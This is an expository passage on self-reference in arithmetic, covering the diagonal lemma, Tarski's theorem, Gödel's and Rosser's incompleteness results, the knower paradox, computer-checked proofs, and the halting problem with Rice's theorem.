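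It also matters whether the equivalence has to be provable or true. In *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016), Lajevardi and Salehi show that a consistent theory can prove an equivalence that is false. The incompleteness theorems imply that some consistent theories wrongly prove their own inconsistency. Such a theory refutes both "0 = 1" and "this theory does not prove 0 = 1", so it proves that the two sentences are equivalent. On the naive view, "0 = 1" therefore says of itself, in this theory, that it is unprovable. It is unprovable, because the theory is consistent, but it is also false. Lajevardi and Salehi therefore count a sentence as a Gödel sentence only if the equivalence is both provable and true.

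This requirement doesn't exclude 0 = 0, for which the equivalences are both provable and true. A stricter criterion counts a sentence as saying of itself that it has the property φ only if the sentence has the form φ(t), where t is a term whose value is the code of φ(t). In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, Halbach (2021) suspects that the logicians Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin implicitly agreed on such a criterion in the 1950s, and it is now named after them. By this criterion, 0 = 0 does not say of itself that it is provable, because it does not consist of Prov applied to a term.

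If the language has a symbol for d, the sentence φ(d(b)) passes, because the value of d(b) is the sentence's own code. The version built from D fails because it contains no term for its own code. It picks out the code by a description, as "the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101" picks out a sentence. No sentence can pass in the plain language of PA with the two-digit coding above, because a term with k symbols has a value of at most 2ᵏ, while the code of any sentence containing that term has more than 2k digits and is therefore larger.

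It would be odd if Gödel's sentence were about itself only in languages with an extra symbol. But it is hard to relax the criterion to allow reference by description or generalisation. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) observe in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that "everything is identical to itself" would then presumably count as self-referential, because the sentence is one of the things it is about.

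Under the criterion, one sentence can also ascribe several properties to itself. Let A be the sentence "A = A". It says of itself that it is identical to itself, that it is identical to A, and that A is identical to it. Grabmayr and colleagues point out that a sentence with n occurrences of its own name can ascribe up to 2ⁿ − 1 properties to itself.

### Coding, formula and construction

Even with a definition of "says of itself", sentences that ascribe the same property to themselves may differ in whether they are provable. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, describe three choices that can affect this: the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and how the sentence is constructed.

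The coding matters, for example, if the property is having an even code. Higuchi's version of the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that ends in a closing bracket. The coding above assigns 19 to a closing bracket, so the sentence's code ends in 9 and is odd, and T refutes the sentence. If we had assigned 22 instead, the code would be even and T would prove the corresponding sentence.

The choice of formula matters, even between formulas that express the same property. Kreisel showed in 1953 that a sentence expressing its own provability may be provable or refutable, depending on which formula expresses provability.

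Halbach adds that Kreisel's result also depended on an unusual construction, and that Gödel's construction gives a provable sentence even for the formula with which Kreisel got a refutable one. Grabmayr and colleagues illustrate the role of the construction in English:

- (1) Sentence (1) is logically derivable from sentence (1).
- (2) Sentence (2) is logically derivable from sentence (1).

Each sentence says that it is derivable from sentence (1). The first is true, since every sentence is derivable from itself, and the second is false. The first refers to itself because the phrase for the chosen property, "derivable from sentence (1)", happens to contain the sentence's name.

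Grabmayr and colleagues propose to exclude such accidents by requiring a uniform construction, one that substitutes, names and combines expressions by a fixed recipe that treats all formulas alike. Gödel's construction is uniform. They also exclude systems of names that allow an endless chain of expressions, each containing a name leading to the next. Together these conditions rule out Kreisel's refutable sentence, but some artificial formulas for provability still give refutable sentences, even with Gödel's construction and an ordinary coding.

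These complications do not affect Gödel's theorem. With the standard formula for provability, all sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to one another, so it does not matter which one we use. Halbach is more doubtful about other properties, and suggests that we should perhaps remain sceptical that arithmetic can fully represent self-reference.

### Direct self-reference

Gödel's sentence refers to itself through a calculation, but Saul Kripke argued that the calculation is unnecessary. In a 1975 example, he used "Jack" as a name for the sentence "Jack is short", so the sentence refers to itself directly. We can name people and sentences as we please, and he saw no reason to forbid this name. *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference* (Kripke, 2020) applies the idea to arithmetic in two ways.

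Kripke's preferred method is to add names to the language. He lists all the formulas with one variable as A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on. For each formula, he adds a new constant aᵢ and an axiom stating that aᵢ equals the code of the sentence Aᵢ(aᵢ). Each sentence Aᵢ(aᵢ) then contains a name for its own code, and the equivalence in the diagonal lemma follows at once from the axiom. The new axioms do not strengthen the theory, because replacing every new constant in a proof with the numeral for its value gives a proof in the original theory. Kripke can therefore prove Gödel's theorem for the extended theory and transfer the result back to the original.

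The other way is to change the coding so that a formula can contain the numeral for its own code. Kripke starts from a prime-power coding like Gödel's but without the prime 2, so that all codes are odd. For each n, he takes the code k of the formula "some x equals n and Aₙ(x)". He then gives the formula "some x equals 2k and Aₙ(x)" the even number 2k as its code. All other formulas keep their odd codes. The recoded formula contains the numeral for its own code, 2k, and expresses that this number has the property Aₙ.

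Kripke concedes that such a coding is somewhat artificial. In *Self-Reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2020) ask whether any reasonable coding could have this feature. Logicians often require codings to be monotonic, meaning that an expression must have a larger code than any of its parts. This rules out Kripke's method with ordinary numerals, because the numeral for n has n smaller numerals as parts. Its code is therefore at least n, and any formula that contains it must have a code larger than n.

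Shorter numerals remove the obstacle. Numerals modelled on binary notation can name 1023 with 71 symbols, where the ordinary numeral needs 1024. With these, Grabmayr and Visser construct a monotonic coding in which every formula φ(x) has an instance that contains the numeral for its own code. They list all expressions and code each one by its position. They reserve positions 16, 32, 64 and so on for expressions that may contain a gap, and fill each gap with the short numeral for the reserved position. The positions in between hold the parts of these expressions, with ordinary numerals as padding. There is enough room because the reserved positions double each time, while the short numerals grow by only a few symbols.

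Halbach has suggested a further requirement, that the numeral for an expression's code must itself have a larger code than the expression, because the numeral acts as a quotation and a quotation contains what it quotes. This excludes all codings in which a formula contains the numeral for its own code, but Grabmayr and Visser find a coding that meets the requirement and in which a sentence can still contain a more complicated term that denotes the sentence's own code. They conclude that either a reasonable coding must satisfy stricter conditions than logicians have usually stated, or the plain language of arithmetic already allows direct self-reference. They also show that the consistency of some formal theories of truth depends on the coding.

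### The charge of circularity

We can construct a sentence that mentions itself, even though we seem to need the finished sentence before we can write the part that mentions it. Gödel wrote in a footnote, which Kripke quotes: "Contrary to appearances, such a proposition involves no faulty circularity". The proof of the diagonal lemma shows why. We start with φ, use it to write β, calculate the code b of β, and put the numeral for b into β to get ψ. Each step uses only what came before it. The only numeral we insert is the one for the code of β, which is a different formula from ψ, and we learn that d(b) is the code of ψ only by calculating d(b).

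Adding a symbol for d to the language is not circular either, even though d must then apply to formulas that contain the symbol "d". The operation works on strings of symbols, so it treats "d" like any other symbol, regardless of its meaning.

Kripke's constructions show that a more direct method need not be circular, though Gödel's footnote might suggest otherwise. "Jack is short" is a string of marks before anyone assigns a meaning to "Jack", so we can write the string first and then name it "Jack". Similarly, we can write the sentence Aᵢ(aᵢ) and calculate its code before adding the axiom that gives aᵢ its value. Kripke makes this claim only for sentences, and says it is not obvious that a proposition could refer to itself directly.

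The conditions under which the sentence is true could also be circular, but not if φ is a formula of arithmetic. For example, whether the code of ψ is even does not depend on whether ψ is true, just as the number of words in a sentence does not depend on whether the sentence is true. The liar sentence is circular in this way, but the circularity comes from the word "true" and would remain however the sentence referred to itself.

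## Unprovable sentences and undefinable truth

The diagonal lemma holds for every formula φ(x). If φ means "not true", the lemma leads to Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If φ means "not provable", it leads to Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, and if φ means "not known", to a paradox about knowledge. T is still PA or a theory that extends it, but may now have extra vocabulary.

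### Tarski's theorem

Suppose T has a formula True(x) and proves the T-schema for it, which is True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of T's language. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). The T-schema gives L ↔ True(⌜L⌝). T therefore proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), so T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory extending PA proves the T-schema for its own language.

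This is the liar argument again, except that the diagonal lemma guarantees that the liar sentence exists. If we keep classical logic, we have to conclude that the formula True(x) does not exist.

The theorem does not assume that T has axioms a program can recognise. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They then took as axioms all the sentences true of the natural numbers, so that "provable" and "true" coincide. This gives the better-known version of Tarski's theorem, that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences.

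Arithmetic can still define truth for a limited class of sentences. A simple existential claim says that some number has a property that a program can check, as in "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes". Such a claim is true exactly when a search for a suitable number succeeds, and a formula can express this. The corresponding liar sentence says that it is not a true simple existential claim. This causes no contradiction, because the sentence amounts to the universal claim that a certain search never succeeds, so it is outside the class and true. Larger limited classes work the same way. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for all of arithmetic, but not for itself.

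### Gödel's first theorem

Unlike True(x), the formula Prov(x) exists if a program can recognise the axioms of T. A program can then check proofs, so a formula can express "y is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x". Prov(x) means that such a y exists. Applying the lemma to ¬Prov(x) gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

*First incompleteness theorem. If T is consistent, it does not prove G. If T is also ω-consistent, it does not prove ¬G.*

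For the first half, suppose T proved G. The proof would have some code n, and T could prove by calculation that n is the code of a proof of G. So T would prove Prov(⌜G⌝). But G implies ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so T would also prove ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) and be inconsistent.

For the second half, suppose T proved ¬G. Then T would prove Prov(⌜G⌝), the claim that some number is the code of a proof of G. By the first half there is no such number, and T proves this separately for 0, 1, 2 and every other number. T would thus prove that a number with a certain property exists, while also proving of each particular number that it lacks the property. This is odd but not contradictory, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these exclusions. Gödel called a theory ω-consistent if it never proves such a combination of statements.

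In the informal introduction to his paper, Gödel assumed that the theory was sound. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* recounts that he promised to replace this with "a purely formal and much weaker" assumption, which was ω-consistency. An even weaker assumption is enough. A theory that proves ¬G also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), which is a simple existential claim and is false. Higuchi therefore assumes only that the simple existential claims T proves are true.

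Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, describe the result in terms of models, the structures in which the axioms of T hold. If T proves neither G nor ¬G, then G is true in some models of T and false in others. If T is sound, the natural numbers are a model in which G is true. In a model where G is false, some element counts as the code of a proof of G, but no finite number of steps from 0 reaches it. Further deduction from T cannot decide G, because every consequence of T holds in both kinds of model.

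### Rosser's sentence

In 1936 Rosser found a sentence for which consistency alone is enough. The lemma gives a sentence R that is provably equivalent to the following claim: *for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.*

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let m be the code of a proof. Since ¬R has no proof, T proves that no number below m encodes one. So T proves that R has a proof without a smaller proof of ¬R, which is equivalent to ¬R. T then proves both R and ¬R, contradicting its consistency.

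Now suppose T is consistent and proves ¬R, and let m be the code of that proof. Since R has no proof, T proves that none of the numbers up to m encodes one. Any proof of R would therefore have a code larger than m, and m would be the smaller proof of ¬R that the claim requires. So T proves R, again a contradiction.

Gödel needed the stronger assumption because T could rule out proofs of G only one number at a time, and there are infinitely many numbers. Here the proof of ¬R sets a bound, so checking finitely many numbers is enough.

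Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, identified the extra assumptions this improvement requires. The proof that T does not prove G uses only the fact that T can confirm actual proofs. With R, both halves of the argument compare codes, so T must also prove some facts about the order of the numbers, such as that every number is one of 0, 1, …, m or greater than m. PA proves these easily, but for logical systems in general, Popescu and Traytel consider the requirement a significant loss of generality.

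### The second theorem

The first half of Gödel's theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. The second theorem comes from carrying out the proof of this inside T. Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses that T is consistent. We now write Prov(φ) for Prov(⌜φ⌝).

Gödel only outlined the proof and promised the details in a sequel, which never appeared. According to *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024), the first rigorous proof came in a 1939 book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, of which Bernays was the main author. They isolated the properties of Prov that the argument needs, and Martin Löb later put these into the form that logicians now use, the three derivability conditions:

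- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- **D2.** T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
- **D3.** T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

D1 holds because we can verify any actual proof by a calculation within T. D2 formalizes the fact that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem of T. It is the hardest to establish because T must prove a general statement about proofs, with no particular proof to check. The second theorem follows in five steps.

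1. T proves G → ¬Prov(G). By D1 and D2, T proves Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G)).
2. By D3, T proves Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G)).
3. A sentence and its negation together imply 0 = 1. So, by D1 and D2 again, T proves Prov(G) → Prov(0 = 1).
4. Therefore T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(G), which gives Con(T) → G.
5. If T proved Con(T), it would prove G. By the first theorem, a consistent T does not.

*Second incompleteness theorem. If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).*

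T also proves the converse, G → Con(T), because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including G. So G is equivalent to Con(T), which we can write down without the diagonal lemma.

The second theorem also shows why the second half of the first theorem, that a theory does not refute its own Gödel sentence, requires more than consistency. Let S be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). S is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA). But S proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that S, which contains PA, is inconsistent too. Because G and Con are equivalent, S refutes its own Gödel sentence. Lajevardi and Salehi cite the exact condition, which is that T leaves G undecided if and only if T remains consistent when we add Con(T) as an axiom.

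### Whether the formula expresses provability

The second theorem depends on which formula stands for provability. Let Prov′(x) mean that x has a proof and that no proof of its negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, no theorem's negation has a proof, so Prov′ is true of the same sentences as Prov. Yet T proves ¬Prov′(0 = 1). T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with code m, and also proves that no number up to m encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code does not count, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code.

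So T proves a sentence that is true exactly when T is consistent, without violating the second theorem. At least one of the derivability conditions must fail for Prov′, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) has readers explain why D2 is likely to fail. Suppose φ and φ → ψ each have a proof that comes before any proof of its negation. A proof of ¬ψ could still come before every proof of ψ. This cannot happen in a consistent theory, but T would need to prove the standard statement of its own consistency to rule it out.

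The 1939 conditions differ from Löb's. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) points out that formulas like Prov′ satisfy the 1939 conditions. Those conditions therefore do not imply that ¬Prov(0 = 1) is unprovable. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) adds that neither set of conditions is enough for the theorem as Gödel first stated it, with consistency expressed as "some formula is unprovable".

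A formula can also satisfy all three of Löb's conditions and have nothing to do with proof. If we let Prov(x) be "x = x", then T proves Prov(φ) for every φ, so D1, D2 and D3 all hold. "Con(T)" is then the false sentence that the code of 0 = 1 differs from itself. A consistent T does not prove this sentence, but that does not show that T cannot prove its own consistency. We can read the second theorem as the claim that T cannot prove its own consistency only if we judge that the formula expresses provability adequately, and Popescu and Traytel stress that this judgement lies outside mathematics. The first theorem does not require this judgement, because its proof uses Prov only to find an undecided sentence.

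This mistake has occurred in practice. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof written by the language model Claude, which eventually reached about 50,000 lines. In an early version, a function meant to list the theorems had to include every theorem but could also include non-theorems. Claude found a very short proof of a statement that looked like the second theorem but was unrelated to it. The reasoning was correct, but the specification was too weak to capture provability.

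### Other theories, and the truth of G

G is undecided only relative to T. If we add G as an axiom, the new theory proves it but has a Gödel sentence of its own. A theory can also prove a weaker theory's Gödel sentence without taking it as an axiom. Let IΣ₁ be the part of PA that allows induction only for simple existential properties. Saitou and Noguchi note that PA proves Con(IΣ₁), so PA proves the Gödel sentence of IΣ₁. Set theory in turn proves Con(PA). The theorem supplies a sentence for each theory, but no single sentence that all theories leave undecided. As Luo and Xu point out, the theory whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic is complete, but no program can list its axioms, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

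Adding an unprovable sentence as an axiom also shortens the proofs of some sentences that T already proves. Saitou and Noguchi checked a theorem of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that the reduction can be as large as we like. For example, adding any sentence that T does not prove makes the smallest code of a proof of some theorem of T less than the logarithm of its previous value.

A variant of G shows how long a proof may have to be. Take a very large number N that a short formula can describe, and let the sentence be "no proof of this sentence has a code below N". If T is sound, the sentence is true, because a proof with a code below N would prove a falsehood. T can prove the sentence by checking every number below N, but every such proof has a code of at least N. Saitou and Noguchi use a function whose value is 16 at 2, 2²⁵⁶ at 3, and 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ at 4. In their coding,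 a text of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ, so if N is the value at 4, the shortest proof has roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters.

Popular accounts are not careful enough about the truth of G. Gödel wrote that it "follows at once" from the fact that G asserts its own unprovability and is indeed unprovable. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* objects that this inference is invalid without a further premise. The counterexample we have already met is "0 = 1" in a theory that, like S, wrongly proves its own inconsistency. There, "0 = 1" is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and it is unprovable but false.

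The missing premise is that the equivalence between G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true, and not just provable in T. This is easy to show for a sentence that comes from the diagonal lemma, even if T is unsound. Popescu and Traytel separate a base theory, used for the calculations, from the theory T whose theorems Prov describes. The base theory proves the equivalence, so the equivalence is true if the base theory is sound. G is then true if and only if T is consistent. This also holds for S, whose Gödel sentence is true even though S refutes it. We can know that G is true only if we know that T is consistent, which matters for the argument that human minds surpass machines.

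### Truth, provability and knowledge

The liar argument used both directions of the T-schema, and provability does not satisfy either direction in general. The implication φ → Prov(φ) fails when φ is G, because G is true and unprovable. The converse, Prov(φ) → φ, is true for every φ if T is sound, but T does not prove every instance of it. For example, the instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances T proves. T does satisfy D1, which says that if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ). This is much weaker than φ → Prov(φ), because it applies only to sentences that T proves.

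The equivalence G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) means only that G's truth and provability differ, because Prov is not required to satisfy the T-schema. The corresponding equivalence for L, L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), produces a contradiction because the T-schema requires True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.

Knowledge, a notion between provability and truth, also leads to a contradiction. Let K(φ) mean that a certain ideal reasoner knows φ. Some truths may be unknown, so we do not assume φ → K(φ). But whatever the reasoner knows is true, which gives K(φ) → φ, and the reasoner can follow any proof in T, which gives a rule like D1. Let N be a sentence that is provably equivalent to ¬K(N). If K(N) held, then N would be true, and so K(N) would not hold. This argument proves ¬K(N) in T, and since N is equivalent to ¬K(N), T also proves N. By the rule, T then proves K(N), which contradicts ¬K(N).

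The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the paradox of the knower, which goes back to a 1960 paper by the American philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague and a 1963 paper by Montague alone. The three cases compare as follows, where P stands for the predicate in each case.

| | Truth (T-schema) | Provability in T | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| If T proves φ, then T proves P(φ) | yes | yes | yes |
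| T proves P(φ) → φ for every φ | yes | no | yes |
| T proves φ → P(φ) for every φ | yes | no | no |
| Result | contradiction | an unprovable sentence | contradiction |

One might object that the reasoner need not know everything that T proves. Montague's theorem replaces the rule with weaker assumptions. It says that no consistent theory extending arithmetic proves all instances of these four principles:

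1. K(φ) → φ.
2. K(K(φ) → φ).
3. K(φ), whenever φ is a truth of logic.
4. K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)).

These principles do not include the assumption that the reasoner knows any arithmetic. To do without it, let A be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which has finitely many axioms but is strong enough for the diagonal lemma. Choose N so that A implies N ↔ ¬K(A → N). One instance of the first principle is K(A → N) → (A → N). The earlier argument, with A → N in place of N inside K, shows that T proves N and ¬K(A → N). Because that argument used only logic, A and this one instance, it is a truth of logic that the instance implies A → N. The reasoner knows this implication by the third principle and the instance by the second. By the fourth principle, the reasoner then knows A → N, which contradicts ¬K(A → N).

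The second principle is the easiest to give up. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) observes that the paradox depends on the reasoner's knowledge of its own truthfulness, and that weakening this assumption can restore consistency while everything known remains true. For example, let K(φ) mean that PA proves φ, and let T be PA with the added axioms K(φ) → φ for every arithmetical φ. All these axioms are true, so T is consistent, and it satisfies the other three principles for arithmetic. The second fails because PA does not prove all the new axioms. This failure is harder to accept for a person, who presumably knows that knowledge is always true.

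Other proposals change different principles. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) restricts the rule that infers K(φ) from a proof of φ, so that whether it applies depends on where φ came from in the proof. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) uses a truth predicate to state that everything known is true. Since no consistent theory has the full T-schema, this principle does not automatically give K(φ) → φ for every φ. The resulting theory is consistent.

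One can also treat "it is known that" or "it is necessary that" as an operator on sentences, like "not", instead of as a predicate of their codes. The diagonal lemma then no longer provides a sentence such as N. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) replies that the rules of modal logic, which studies such operators, do not prevent anyone from adding a sentence q and stipulating that it is equivalent to "not necessarily q". It derives a contradiction from this stipulation but concedes that the stipulation may not define a legitimate proposition. This doubt does not arise for predicates, because the lemma proves that the sentence exists.

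### Computer-checked proofs

Natarajan Shankar began checking the first theorem by computer in 1986, and Russell O'Connor and John Harrison later produced proofs in other systems. The second theorem took longer, because a proof assistant has to verify that T itself proves general facts about its own proofs. Lawrence Paulson gave the first full computer-checked proof, which he describes in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), along with gaps and errors he found in the literature. He used finite sets built up from the empty set instead of numbers, and the theory of these sets is as expressive as PA.

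Paulson's version of the second theorem assumed that the theory was sound, but Popescu and Traytel showed that consistency is enough. Their main aim was generality, so they listed abstract properties instead of fixing a language or a coding, and recorded which ones each theorem uses. This exposed an assumption that textbooks leave unstated. The proof of the second half of the first theorem moves from "nothing is a proof of G" to "for every number n, T proves that n is not the code of a proof of G". This step assumes that T can also rule out any numbers that don't code a proof at all.

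They also found that the first theorem does not need the law of excluded middle. Without that law, however, it needs a somewhat stronger form of ω-consistency, which also bars T from disproving the statement that no number has the property.

The abstract approach exposed a gap in Robert Jeroslow's well-known variant of the second theorem, which does not use D2. Jeroslow expressed consistency as "no sentence has both a proof and a refutation" and used a sentence J that is equivalent to Prov(¬J). Because J is a claim that something is provable, a condition like D3 gives J → Prov(J). So J implies that both J and ¬J are provable. If T proved its consistency in this sense, it would prove ¬J and then, by D1, Prov(¬J), which is equivalent to J, so T would be inconsistent. Popescu and Traytel found that the published argument treats two formulas as identical when they are only equivalent, and that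 the theorem does not follow from its stated assumptions. The error does not affect ordinary arithmetic, for which Saitou and Noguchi have since checked Jeroslow's theorem in full.

As far as Saitou and Noguchi know, theirs are the first complete computer-checked proofs of both theorems that stay entirely within arithmetic. The first theorem holds for much weaker theories than the second. For the first, T only needs to contain a theory called R₀ and to be right about simple existential claims. The axioms of R₀ are the correct sums and products of particular numbers, the statements that different numbers are not equal, and, for each n, the statement that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. R₀ has no induction and proves hardly any general laws, but it can confirm individual calculations. Their proof of the second theorem assumes only that T is consistent, but requires T to contain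 IΣ₁, because they use induction to establish D3, a general statement about proofs.

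## The halting problem

Gödel had to encode formulas as numbers before a formula could refer to formulas. Programs routinely operate on programs, because a program is a text and programs take texts as input. A compiler translates other programs, and a text editor can open its own source code. Computers store both texts and numbers as strings of digits, so we can treat a program's input as either.

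A universal program U takes the text of a program p and an input x, and runs p on x. It halts with the same output as p if p halts, and otherwise runs for ever. Turing's universal machine was the first example, and every interpreter for a programming language is another. Halting is semi-decidable because, if p halts on x, running U will eventually confirm it. The halting problem is to find a program that always answers "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it doesn't.

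### The proof

Written as code, the halting argument starts from a supposed program H, where H(p, x) always returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. From H we build a program D that does the opposite of what H predicts:

    D(p):
        if H(p, p) = "yes":
            loop for ever
        else:
            halt

Run on its own text, D halts exactly when H(D, D) returns "no". Either answer is wrong, so H does not exist.

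This is the diagonal argument, with programs as both rows and columns:

| In the proof | In the table |
|---|---|
| whether program a halts on input x | the entry E(a,x), which is 1 or 0 |
| D calls H(p, p) | the diagonal entry for p |
| D loops on "yes" and halts on "no" | the flip |
| D is itself a program | the flipped diagonal is a row |
| running D on its own text | the place where that row meets the diagonal |

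D uses only the diagonal entries, so the proof also shows that no program can decide the narrower question of whether p halts on its own text for every program p.

The argument also works without the false assumption that a correct halting test exists. If H is any actual program offered as a halting test, then D is an actual program too. If H(D, D) returns "yes" or "no", the answer is wrong, as before. If H(D, D) never returns an answer, D never gets past its first line, so it runs for ever. A test that never gives a wrong answer must therefore fail to answer for D, even though we know that D runs for ever.

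### Why the universal program survives

The same argument seems to threaten U. The table U(p, x) has a row for every computable function, and U is a program, so we can compute its diagonal and add 1 to each entry:

    d(x) = U(x, x) + 1

Since d is computable, it has a row. If we also write d for its text, we get U(d, d) = U(d, d) + 1, which no number satisfies. This is not a contradiction, because d never returns a number on its own text. It calls U, which runs d on the same text, which calls U again, and so on for ever, so both sides of the equation are undefined.

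In the terms of the general theorem, the possible values are the numbers and "undefined", and "undefined" is a fixed point of adding 1, because a program that waits for a value that never arrives cannot add anything to it. "Undefined" is also a fixed point of every other computable change that waits for the value. A program could return 0 for every value without waiting, but then 0 is a fixed point. To change every value, including "undefined", a program would have to detect that a computation will never end, which is what H was supposed to do.

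By contrast, no program can list all the total computable functions and calculate each of them on any input, as Avigad (2005) explains in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*. If a program could do this for a list of total computable functions k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on, then the function that sends x to kₓ(x) + 1 would also be total and computable, but it would be missing from the list. This gives a second proof that H does not exist, because with H we could fill every gap in U's table with 0 and so list all the total computable functions. It also means that a programming language in which every program halts cannot express all of these functions.

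### What Turing proved

Turing's main theorem in 1936 was about machines that print binary digits. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. If a machine could test whether any given machine is circle-free, it could go through all machine numbers in order, keep the circle-free ones, and print a sequence β by flipping the n-th digit printed by the n-th machine on the list. β would be computable yet differ from every computable sequence, so no machine can perform this test. Hamkins and Nenu report the philosopher Peter Millican's view that Turing probably found this argument by experimenting with Richard's paradox, replacing "definable in English" with "computable". In a footnote where the argument begins, Turing cites pages of a textbook that discuss such paradoxes.

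Turing worried that this proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he added a second one. In it, a machine uses the test to copy out the diagonal digits unchanged. Eventually it reaches its own number, n. If the test classifies the machine as circle-free, the machine has to find its own n-th digit, but its instruction for that digit is to copy that same digit, so it gets stuck and is circular. If the test classifies the machine as circular, it skips itself and goes on printing for ever, so it is circle-free.

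Turing then showed that no machine can test whether a given machine ever prints 0. Suppose one could. For any machine p, let pₖ be a copy of p that prints some other symbol in place of the first k zeros. Let q be a machine that tests p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and prints 0 only if it finds one that never prints 0. Then p prints infinitely many zeros if and only if q never prints 0, which we could find out by applying the test to q. The same method works for ones, so we could find out whether p is circle-free, which Turing had just proved impossible.

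Hamkins and Nenu point out that this proof is unusual because the test has to be applied to a machine that itself runs the test. A more ordinary reduction would fail, since circle-freeness is strictly harder than halting. Even a machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could not decide circle-freeness. Proving circle-freeness undecidable therefore proves less than the halting theorem. The detour through circle-freeness was also unnecessary, since a direct proof can use a program that runs the test on itself and prints 0 exactly when the result is that it won't. Turing needed the printing result for the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the question of whether a mechanical method can decide which formulas of logic are provable. He reduced printing to provability, so the answer is no.

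Hamkins and Nenu give Turing qualified credit for the halting theorem because of his result about printing. They consider this fair by the standards of mathematics, where people also credit Gödel with versions of his first theorem that don't assume ω-consistency.

### Rice's theorem

Whether a program halts is one of many undecidable questions about what programs do. Rice's theorem, named after the American logician Henry Gordon Rice, covers nearly all of them.

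*Rice's theorem. Let P be a property that some computable partial functions have and others lack. No program decides, for every program, whether the function it calculates has P.*

To derive this from the halting theorem, suppose a program R decides P. The function that is undefined everywhere either has P or lacks it. Assume that it lacks P; otherwise use the opposite property. Choose a program q whose function has P. For any program p and input x, we can write a program C:

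    C(y):
        run p on x
        return the output of q on y

If p halts on x, C computes the same function as q, and that function has P. If p does not halt on x, C never reaches its second line, so its function is undefined everywhere and lacks P. Running R on the text of C would therefore determine whether p halts on x, and no program can determine this for every p and x.

By Rice's theorem, no program can determine in every case whether a given program ever outputs 7, or whether it sorts every list correctly. The theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, not to properties of its text or running time. For example, whether a program contains a loop and whether it halts on input 0 within a thousand steps are both decidable.

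Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff, in *Generalizations of Rice's Theorem, Applicable to Executable and Non-Executable Formalisms*, prove Rice's theorem without using halting. Suppose a program R could decide whether any program's behavior has a property P. They take one program that has P and one that lacks it, and build a program c that applies R to its own text. If R returns "yes", c behaves like the program that lacks P, and otherwise like the one that has it, so R is wrong about c. This proof requires that a program can obtain its own text, which the recursion theorem guarantees. It works for any system of names for functions that has a few modest capabilities, even if nothing in that system can be run.

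### Incompleteness from undecidability

The halting theorem also gives a proof of Gödel's first theorem that avoids the diagonal lemma. Let T be a sound theory, such as PA, whose axioms a program can recognise. Avigad considers a procedure that attempts to decide whether program m halts on input x. It runs m on x while searching through the proofs of T for a proof that m does not halt on x. It answers "yes" if m halts and "no" if it finds such a proof.

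Since T is sound, every answer is correct. But no program decides halting, so for some m and x there is never an answer. In that case m does not halt on x, and T does not prove this. T also does not prove that m halts on x, because that is false.

Building D from this attempted test gives a specific example. In Avigad's version, m is a program that takes x, searches T for a proof that program x does not halt on input x, and halts if it finds one. If T proved that m does not halt on its own text, m would find the proof and halt. T would then also prove that m halts, since this can be checked by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, m runs for ever on its own text, but T does not prove that it does. The sentence "m runs for ever on its own text" is a version of G, with "the search for a proof of this never ends" in place of "this has no proof". As with G, the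 argument needs only the consistency of T, and a strong enough T can carry it out, which leads to the second incompleteness theorem.

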